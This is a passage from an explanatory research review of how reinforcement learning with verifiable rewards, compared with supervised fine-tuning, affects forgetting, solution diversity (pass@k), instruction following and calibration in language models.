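GRPO learned more than SFT in three of the six cases, so learning less does not by itself explain how it avoided damage. In further tests, lowering SFT's learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data. The forgetting was therefore not merely the result of too high a learning rate.

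### Predicting how much a model forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what determines forgetting by using a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The digit task was to tell even from odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so many different policies could score 100%.

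Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the base network and the trained one, measured on the new task. A single curve based on this divergence fitted both reinforcement learning and SFT, and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34–58%. The training steps that changed the KL divergence most tended to point in the direction that raised the loss on clothing.

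The result is useful because a developer can measure the divergence on the new task without knowing which old skills are at risk. But in the language models, the same kind of curve explained only 71% of the variation. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

### Why a model's own attempts keep it close

Suppose the network sees a handwritten 4. It answers "4" with probability 40%, each of the other four even digits with probability 10%, and an odd digit with probability 20%. Its answer is even, and therefore right, 80% of the time.

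1. In reinforcement learning, the network samples answers from these probabilities. It can't sample an answer to which it gives no probability.
2. The reward removes the odd digits and treats all the even ones alike.
3. The answers that remain follow the old probabilities divided by 0.8, which gives 50% for "4" and 12.5% for each of the others.
4. The update moves the network a little towards this target, and the process repeats from the new position.

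No other policy that is always right lies closer to the original. Let π be the original policy, π(S) its probability of a right answer, and q the target in step 3. For any policy q′ that is always right,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q' \,\|\, \pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q' \,\|\, q) - \ln \pi(S).$$

The last term is the same for every q′, and the first is zero only if q′ equals q. The smallest possible divergence is therefore −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

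SFT moves towards whatever the examples contain. In one version of the experiment, the examples labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1". These labels are correct under the rules of the task, but they pull the network much further away:

| Policy after training | "4" | "0" | "2", "6" or "8" | Odd digits | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
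| Closest policy that is always right | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Always "4" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Always "0" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated updates lead to the closest policy under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. In a simplified model from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), training without a KL penalty leaves only the methods that were most likely at the start. This result corresponds to the third row of the table, which is still much closer to the original than the fourth.

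If distance is what matters, supervised training on the right examples should also cause little forgetting. The digit task is simple enough that the researchers could calculate the closest policy for each picture and use labels drawn from it for SFT. The model trained on these "oracle" labels retained more of its other abilities than the one trained by reinforcement learning, probably because the labels came directly from the closest policy, while reinforcement learning only tends toward it. Nobody can calculate such labels for ordinary language tasks, which have an enormous number of possible right responses. A practical substitute is SFT on examples written by a model trained with reinforcement learning, which matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and retaining other abilities.

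A further comparison on the chemistry questions showed that GRPO forgets less than SFT because it trains on the model's own text. Lai and colleagues had proposed that the advantage comes from learning from mistakes, but a method that rewarded the model's own right answers and ignored its wrong ones forgot about as little as GRPO. Another method used outside examples of both right and wrong answers, and it behaved like SFT. Outcome-based reward gets this benefit because it needs only a score, so the model can learn from text it wrote itself.

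### Problems with the KL account

Chen and colleagues agree that training a model on its own attempts protects its other abilities, but they found a looser link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. This isn't directly comparable with the 71% above, which comes from a curve fitted to different experiments. Some individual cases also contradict the rule that more divergence means more forgetting. When a small Qwen model learned general knowledge from examples written by the larger Llama model, the divergence was 9.2 and its other scores fell by 11.9 points. When it learned from its own earlier correct answers, the divergence was only 3.0, but its other scores fell by 14.0 points.

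The second case poses a different problem for the theory. A model's own correct answers are samples from the always-correct policy closest to the model's current one, so training on them should be nearly harmless. But in several experiments, SFT on a fixed set of these answers caused severe forgetting. This may be because the model wrote only five attempts per prompt, and training repeatedly on a few fixed texts favours their exact wording. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data, there was little or no forgetting.

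Learning from its own attempts doesn't always protect a model from forgetting. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as a bell curve that had to reach a new target. With a single curve, the method representing reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than the one representing SFT, because it had to move its only curve away from the old position. With two curves, it could move one and leave the other in place, but it began to forget again when the new target was very far away. These results support the idea that broad pretraining protects a model, since such a model probably already has something close to the new skill. They also suggest that the protection weakens on tasks unlike anything in pretraining.

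A study of attention heads, the units that calculate a model's attention weights, also gives reason to doubt that KL divergence fully explains forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) searched the 576 heads of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for a circuit, meaning a set of heads whose activity determines the answer to a chemistry question. They replaced the activity of some heads with activity from an altered question and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The base model's circuit had 297 heads. After training on science questions, the SFT model's circuit contained 52% of them and the reinforcement learning model's contained 68%, even though the reinforcement learning model had the larger KL divergence from the base model.

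The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning is smaller than it looks, because each circuit includes about half of all the heads. Even randomly chosen circuits of these sizes would share 46% and 51% of their heads with the base model's. SFT's overlap was thus only 6 points above chance, and reinforcement learning's was 17 points above. The study covers one model, and its reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model. It also measured KL divergence on old tasks, not on the new one as Shenfeld and colleagues did. The circuits answer chemistry questions, so their survival is weak evidence about other skills.

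Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means that two models have the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 against its base model, while the SFT model scored 0.56. SFT apparently changed much more than the form of the model's answers.

### How a teacher's wording can cause wrong answers

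Training on correct examples can harm an old skill through the examples' style alone. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple model in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. The model chooses between two meanings, each of which can be worded in several ways, just as "4" and "four" express the same number. It gives each wording a score and picks the one with the highest.

Suppose an old question has the answer "no", and "no" leads "yes" by 0.3 in score. The teacher for a new task is always right but has a favourite way of saying "yes" and no strong preference among ways of saying "no". Imitating this teacher raises the favourite "yes" by 0.5 and the best "no" by 0.1, and some of this carries over to the old question. The lead of "yes" is now

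$$-0.3 + (0.5 - 0.1) = +0.1,$$

so the model gets the old question wrong, although every example it learned from was right.

Because a right-or-wrong reward depends only on the result, it gives every wording of the correct answer the same score. In the theory, a model that starts with no preference among wordings therefore never develops one, and it keeps its old accuracy. But real models do start with preferences, and real training estimates gradients from samples, while the proof uses exact ones. The theory explains one way SFT can cause forgetting, but it doesn't measure how much of the forgetting in large models happens this way.

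### What mathematics training does to other skills

A model trained with rewards can forget less than one trained with SFT and still end up worse than it started, so a developer also wants to know how it compares with the model before training. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model only on mathematics, and it also improved at conversation and programming, gaining 24 points on HumanEval and 17 on a second programming test.

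Some of these gains probably came from learning to respond like an assistant. When Yin and colleagues applied the same mathematics training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, it gained less than 2 points on HumanEval and 2.5 on the conversation benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Llama also belongs to a different model family, which may partly explain the smaller gains. Better formatting doesn't fully explain the 4B model's improvement in mathematics. Its reasoning errors on a standard test fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of the problems, and it rarely gave right answers in the wrong format even before training.

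On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the 4B model scored 43.4% both before and after mathematics training with a right-or-wrong checker. When it was trained with a learned reward instead, it scored 49.0%, whether the training used chat prompts or mathematics problems. This is weak evidence that the checker held back the model's scientific knowledge. The difference is 11 questions, and two runs of another recipe that differed only in their random seed scored 45.0% and 49.0%. Chat training with two smaller reward models gave 41.9% and 42.9%.

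The learned reward had no general advantage on checkable tasks either. When used for training on the same mathematics problems, the checker and the learned reward led to similar mathematics scores, and the checker led to slightly higher programming scores.

Larger models gave less consistent results. Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The table shows results for one mathematics test and ten of those 14 benchmarks.

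| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Science (chemistry) | 42.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
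| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

The two models moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 benchmarks. Overall, Qwen improved on 8 and got worse on 6, while Gemma improved on 4 and got worse on 10. Both got worse on HaluEval, two safety tests and instruction following.

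The models' starting points may explain part of the contrast. Qwen was a base model, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and had less to gain from practice at answering questions. On the planning benchmark, Gemma began 15 points ahead, and the two finished about level. Qwen's large gain on CoQA probably also reflects better-formed answers, since its starting score of 11.8 is very low for a model of its size. Cheng and colleagues' own theory is that training changes how often a model chooses each strategy, which helps or harms another task depending on the strategies that task needs.

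SFT did more damage than GRPO here too. After SFT on mathematics solutions by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks and Qwen on ten. But the Qwen model also learned more mathematics from SFT, scoring 63.0% on a 2024 competition exam compared with 33.1% after GRPO, so this is not a comparison of damage at equal gains in mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen forgot less than Gemma because its teacher came from the same family. Chen and colleagues' results don't support this as a general rule, because they used a Llama teacher and the Llama student forgot more than the Qwen student on all three tasks.

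### Mixing the training prompts

If damage comes from conflicting updates, also training on the skill at risk should prevent much of it. Yin and colleagues replaced half of their mathematics problems with chat prompts and scored everything with the learned reward. The mathematics score barely changed, from 78.8% to 78.6%, while AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.3% to 54.0%. When they scored the mathematics half with the checker instead, mathematics rose to 81.0% and AlpacaEval 2 fell to 46.5%. Ye and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from mixing ordinary picture questions with their coordinate plots.

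Training on the two kinds of prompt one after the other gave a more direct test of damage. When the chat-trained model was then trained on mathematics with the checker, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2% and its GPQA score from 49.0% to 41.9%. However, its score on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended replies, rose slightly, from 79.4% to 80.2%. When the second stage instead used questions from many subjects, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell only to 60.4%. Training on a narrow set of problems thus seems to have weakened something that AlpacaEval 2 measures, while training on a broader set with the same type of reward mostly did not.

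Training on a mixture of tasks mainly protects the abilities those tasks train. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training. Its score on CodeContests rose to 30.2%, compared with 23.6% after mathematics alone. Its score on ToolUse, which tests skills that neither kind of problem trains, fell slightly further, to 20.6%. Its safety scores partly recovered but stayed below the base model's.

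### What these benchmarks can reveal

None of these benchmarks counted towards the reward, so they test understanding in the sense used here, but a low score can have causes other than poor understanding. HaluEval asks for a yes or a no, so random guessing would score about 50%. Both of the SFT models trained by Cheng and colleagues scored 0.0%. Forgetting facts can't explain that score, so the models must have failed to give answers that the scoring program could read. The same probably applies to the SFT model in the study by Yin and colleagues that scored 10.1% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Some of the forgetting attributed to SFT is therefore a failure to answer in the expected form.

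Reinforcement learning can cause such failures too. Cheng and colleagues describe a ToolUse prompt that asked for five facts about axolotls. The trained Qwen model could still make the correct call, but it then simulated more of the conversation and repeated the call, so the program marked the response wrong. In a HaluEval example, by contrast, the model answered in the right format but accepted a false claim about which of two magazines came first, which the base model had rejected. Format doesn't explain that mistake, though a single example can't show how common such errors are.

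A low score early in training can also be temporary. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the 4B model scored 58.5% on HumanEval at the start, 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics problems, and 81.1% after five. (The 7.3% score comes from a separate run with the same settings.) Testing only after the first pass would have suggested that training on mathematics had destroyed the model's ability to program. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that had seemed forgotten. Most of the scores in this section come from one or a few attempts per question under standard prompts, so they don't show whether a model has lost a skill or still has it but didn't use it.

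Averages can also hide damage. Across the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen's average rose by 3.4 points and Gemma's by 0.9. Without CoQA, Qwen's rose by only 0.5 and Gemma's fell by 1.1. A developer who saw only these averages would conclude that little had changed, even though Qwen lost about 8 points on each of the two safety tests. The finding that reinforcement learning barely affects existing skills is based largely on such averages.

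The benchmarks also cover only part of what "general understanding" usually means. They consist mostly of short, separate questions that state what to do. A model could keep all its scores and still get worse at noticing something nobody asked about, such as the first bug in Sutskever's example.

Finally, none of the language models that these groups trained with rewards had more than 14 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the link between KL divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models. A larnetwork may have more room to keep skills separate, but they found no such benefit between 3 and 14 billion parameters in their own SFT experiments.

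## Does the model lose ways of solving problems?

A model's score can rise during training even if the model loses all but one of its methods for solving problems. A score based on a few attempts is unlikely to show this loss, because a method that works one time in fifty adds almost nothing to the average. Researchers therefore have a model attempt the same problems many times, before and after training, and compare which problems it solves at least once and the methods it uses.

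### What pass@k measures

Suppose a model solves problem i with probability p<sub>i</sub> on each attempt. Its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>k</sup>, so over n problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

Before training, a model might solve one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second.

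| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is better for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model is better if the user can check a hundred answers, for instance by running each generated program against a set of tests.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers collect N attempts per problem, count the c right ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

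$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

With one right answer in four attempts, half of all pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

Large values of k also give credit for lucky guesses. Random guessing gets 99% of four-option multiple-choice questions right at least once in 16 attempts.

### The dispute over new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared base models with their RLVR versions on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On 30 hard competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23 before training and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a longer run with the same base model, the share of new competition problems solved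 in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3% over 450 training steps, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Making the trained model's answers more random recovered only part of the lost coverage, and adding a KL penalty lowered pass@128.

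Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve. They found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions could take it beyond that limit.

Later studies mostly support the idea that RLVR works by making existing solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each. However, these problems were not especially hard for the base model, which got them right 23.5% of the time on average.

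*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports a harder test of 20 publicly released models, all trained from models that already reasoned at length. Each model attempted every problem eight times. Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and "reach". Reach is the trained model's success on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's success on problems where the trained model finished all eight and got every one wrong. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set of physics or mathematics problems.

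Even those few new successes were mostly chance. Yang checked 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem:

- The base model solved 87 when it had 56 more attempts.
- Another 22 disappeared when the models wrote new responses.
- Nine differed only in the form of the answer.
- Three reflected better physics.

There was little sign of loss either. In 5,400 comparisons, only the trained model solved the problem 392 times, and only the base model solved it 457 times.

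Coverage sometimes grows. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 96.3% of 300 problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed on only one that the starting model had solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might have shrunk it further. Wen and colleagues had also found wider coverage on hard competition problems when they counted only solutions with sound reasoning.

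Longer training may help too. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training on varied tasks improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But these average gains don't show whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable at using those it already had.

### Fewer routes, including some unfamiliar ones

To compare solution methods, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses from Qwen3-14B-Base to each of 240 questions in mathematics, programming and science, and another 16 from the version they had trained on mathematics. A language model then grouped the responses to each question by "route", the main idea of the solution. Algebra and exhaustive search count as different routes, but two calculations that differ only in notation or an arithmetic slip count as the same one.

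After training, the mean number of routes to a solution per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a certain distance apart in a list. Of the base model's 16 responses, eight used binary search on a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search. The trained model had settled on one method that worked, like the people in Schwartz's experiment who repeated one working sequence of button presses, though in this case the method was also a good one.

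Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In another programming question, the task was to find places where one pattern occurs close to another. The base model always compared positions pair by pair, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 responses.

The base model may already use a route that doesn't appear in its 16 responses. If it uses a route 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that the route won't appear in 16 attempts. A second batch from the base model would therefore also contain some routes missing from the first, so part of the 12.7% must come from chance. In the pattern question, the base model could have used binary search up to about 17% of the time, and its absence from 16 responses still wouldn't be surprising. The trained model's rate of 69% is clearly higher,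 but binary search could be an old route that became more common.

### How the same process can narrow or widen coverage

To explain these results, Cheng and colleagues use a simple model in which a response has two stages. The model first picks a strategy z for the problem x, then carries it out to reach an answer y:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

Training on some problems changes the choice of strategy on similar ones. In the limit of long training with a very small KL penalty, only the strategies that the training problems favoured most survive, and they keep their original proportions. If S is the set of surviving strategies and M the set that works on a new problem, the chance of picking a working strategy becomes

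$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the base model's probability.

Training can raise or lower a model's chance of solving a problem without teaching it a new strategy. Suppose a base model uses counting 70% of the time, algebra 28% and symmetry 2%, and a new problem can be solved only by symmetry. If training leaves only counting and algebra, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt falls from 2% to 0. If training leaves only algebra and symmetry, that chance rises to 2/30, or 6.7%, and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 28% to 67%.

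Coverage at N attempts therefore depends mainly on problems with a success rate near one in N. Cheng and colleagues prove this for an idealised model that always succeeds once it picks a working strategy. With 1,024 attempts, their theorem gives these two examples:

- **Coverage narrows** by more than 10 points if training removes every working strategy on at least 20% of the problems, and the base model's success rate was above 0.29% on at least 95% of them.
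- **Coverage widens** by more than 5 points if the base model's success rate was at most 0.024% on at least 20% of the problems, and the trained model's is above 0.29% on at least 95% of them.

Their experiments produced both outcomes. Each cell shows the score before and after training on mathematics, in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1,024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1,024 |
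|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

The clearest growth was on BoxNet, a set of puzzles about moving boxes to their targets, which both models rarely solved at first. In one puzzle, the blue box has to go to a neighbouring square before it can reach its target. The base Gemma model failed all 1,024 attempts, and the plan the researchers examined delivered only the red box. After training on mathematics, Gemma solved the puzzle 749 times. Its pass@1 on BoxNet still fell, because it gave 2,819 fewer right answers on the 16 puzzles it could already solve and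 only 1,011 more on 14 it could not solve before.

The changes on the two competition exams are much less certain because each exam has only 30 questions. Qwen's drop on the 2024 exam comes from two questions. In 1,024 attempts, the base model had answered one of them correctly three times and the other once.

The choice of training problems also matters, as it did for scores in other subjects. When the researchers added programming problems to Qwen's training, its BoxNet coverage reached 67%. On CodeContests, its coverage fell to 60.5%, below the base model's, even though its pass@1 rose.

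### Why old successes fade during training

Catastrophic forgetting usually follows a change of task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) describes a form that occurs even when the training problems stay the same. The paper calls it endogenous because the model's own changes cause it.

Once a model always solves a problem, that problem gives GRPO no training signal, but updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters. If the success rate then slips, some attempts fail and the model can relearn the problem. But if it falls so far that every attempt fails, the training signal disappears again, and the model has no correct answer to learn from. Also, as the model starts to favour one method, it produces fewer examples of the others to reinforce.

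A rising average can hide losses on individual problems, so Shen and colleagues split the net change into two parts. If a model's success rate on a problem goes from 10% to 80% and then down to 50%, its "attained gain" is 70 points and its "unrecovered loss" is 30, for a net gain of 40. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, the attained gain averaged 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss 17.5, so pass@1 rose by only 10.7 points.

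To test whether the changing sequence of examples causes forgetting, the researchers saved the successful responses from GRPO runs. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of each base model on those responses in their original order and another copy on the same responses in random order. Each cell gives the ordered result first and the shuffled result second.

| Model and task | pass@1 (%) | pass@64 (%) | Unrecovered loss (points) |
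|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic puzzles | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B, mathematics | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B, programming | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

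The original order caused more forgetting in all six cases and lower pass@64 in five. Since both copies learned from the same texts, the order must have caused the difference. The pattern was similar when the researchers included successes from groups in which every attempt was right, so forgetting doesn't occur only because mastered problems drop out. The experiment replaced the reward with imitation, so it can't show how much of the forgetting in a real RLVR run comes from the order.

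A rare method can also fade while its problem is still contributing to training. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of N attempts leads to an update without containing the rare method. If μ is the overall chance of a right answer and τ the chance of a right answer by the rare method, the probability is

$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

With μ = 50% and τ = 2%, the chance that a group produces an update but misses the rare correct method is 48% for groups of two, 84% for groups of eight, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. The risk is greatest for groups of a practical size, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare method. An update that makes the common solutions more likely must make other answers less likely, and these can include correct ones that the group missed.

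Plyusov and colleagues reduce this effect by giving less weight to problems on which most attempts succeed. With eight attempts per problem during training, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% without extra computation.

### Replaying past successes

Shen and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They stored the model's correct answers during training and trained it to imitate some of them, in addition to learning from its new attempts. They chose stored answers more often for problems with a low recent success rate, and waited before using the same problem again. The table compares pass@64 with and without this replay.

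| Model and task | Base model | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 63.6% | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B, mathematics | 60.2% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 77.3% | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 84.8% | 70.3% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 85.8% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, programming | 80.8% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic puzzles | 76.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
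| Qwen2.5-3B, letter arithmetic | 22.4% | 31.8% | 59.4% |

Ordinary GRPO reduced coverage by 6 to 18 points in mathematics and programming, and replay prevented most of that loss. Accuracy (pass@1) was higher with replay in seven of the eight cases and 0.9 points lower in the other. This narrowing is therefore largely avoidable, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest in the study. Replay rewards no new behaviour and only keeps old successes in the training, so its effect also supports the view that the model loses them under ordinary GRPO.

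In letter arithmetic, the model must replace letters with digits to make a sum correct. With ordinary GRPO, the model largely stopped improving within 150 steps, as the share of training puzzles with both right and wrong attempts fell towards zero. Its pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so it solved each puzzle either nearly every time or not at all. With replay, the model kept learning and reached a pass@1 of 58.6%.

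### Lost or only rare?

A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small. Repeated sampling can therefore never prove that a strategy has gone. It can only set a limit on how common the strategy is. If a model fails k times out of k, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1-0.05^{1/k}\approx \frac{3}{k}.$$

This is about 17% after 16 attempts, 4.6% after 64 and 0.29% after 1,024.

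Selecting problems based on a few lucky successes adds further bias. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that the base model and the trained model had both failed in all 16 attempts, but that a third setup, RL-REPLACE, had solved at least once. RL-REPLACE's success rate on these problems was 9.4% at first but fell to 3.6% with 256 attempts. A list of problems that only the base model solved has the same bias, so it overstates how much the trained model has lost.

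The best candidate for a real loss comes from Cheng and colleagues. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, for example by sorting the list first. After training on mathematics and programming, it failed all 1,024 times because every program it wrote was too slow. Chance can't explain a drop from 37% to less than 0.3%. But the result doesn't establish that the model lost the method, since a prompt that suggests sorting the numbers might bring it back.

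A rare method may be effectively lost to further training. If a method works once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success, so RLVR can seldom reinforce it. But a user who knows what to ask for may be able to get the model to use the method again by adding one sentence to the prompt.

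## Do instruction following, calibration and admitting ignorance get worse?

Users often want more than a right answer. They may ask for a particular language or format, or want to know how certain the answer is. They may also ask a question that has no answer. A checker that scores only the final answer gives no credit for following the format or being honest about uncertainty, and it marks "I don't know" as wrong.

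### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other response gets 0. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a problem right, guessing gets it an average reward of 0.1. Saying "I don't know" gets it 0, because that doesn't match the reference answer. Guessing therefore gets a higher average reward than admitting ignorance, as long as the model has some chance of being right.

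GRPO updates the model according to this difference. Suppose that in ten attempts the model makes one lucky guess, gives eight wrong answers and says "I don't know" once. The mean reward is 0.1, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +0.9 (before any scaling), while "I don't know" gets −0.1, the same as the wrong answers. Problems that the model never solves produce no update, so they don't discourage "I don't know", but developers often leave them out of training.

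A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c, then an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Guessing breaks even at a 10% chance of being right when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1/9, at 50% when the penalty is 1, and at 75% when it is 3. With a penalty of 1, a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 0.8 on average. But a penalty only leads to good decisions if the model can tell how likely it is to be right.

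### Confidence before and after training

A model is well calibrated if it gets 70% of its answers right when its confidence is 70%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into groups B<sub>m</sub> by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model gives 80 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 20 answers at 50% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14.

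Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and tracked its confidence on a 30-question exam. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The trained model got only about 42% of the answers right, and confidence can't exceed 1, so its wrong answers must have had a mean confidence of at least 0.96. (The study's calibration scores for the same exam imply lower confidence, so they seem to use a different measure.)

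The table shows averages over five mathematics tests. "Token confidence" comes from the probabilities the model gave to its words, and "stated confidence" is a number the model wrote after its answer. The last column measures the gap between confidence and accuracy only in groups where confidence was higher. RLCR and DCPO are training methods that also reward calibration.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence |
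|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, token confidence | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| After GRPO, token confidence | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Before training, stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| After GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| After RLCR, stated confidence | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| After DCPO, stated confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

Calibration error fell after GRPO on both measures, mainly because accuracy rose closer to confidence that was already too high. Overconfidence rose when measured from token probabilities but fell when the model stated a number. However, the stated number became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 61% of the time before training and 53% afterwards, barely better than chance.

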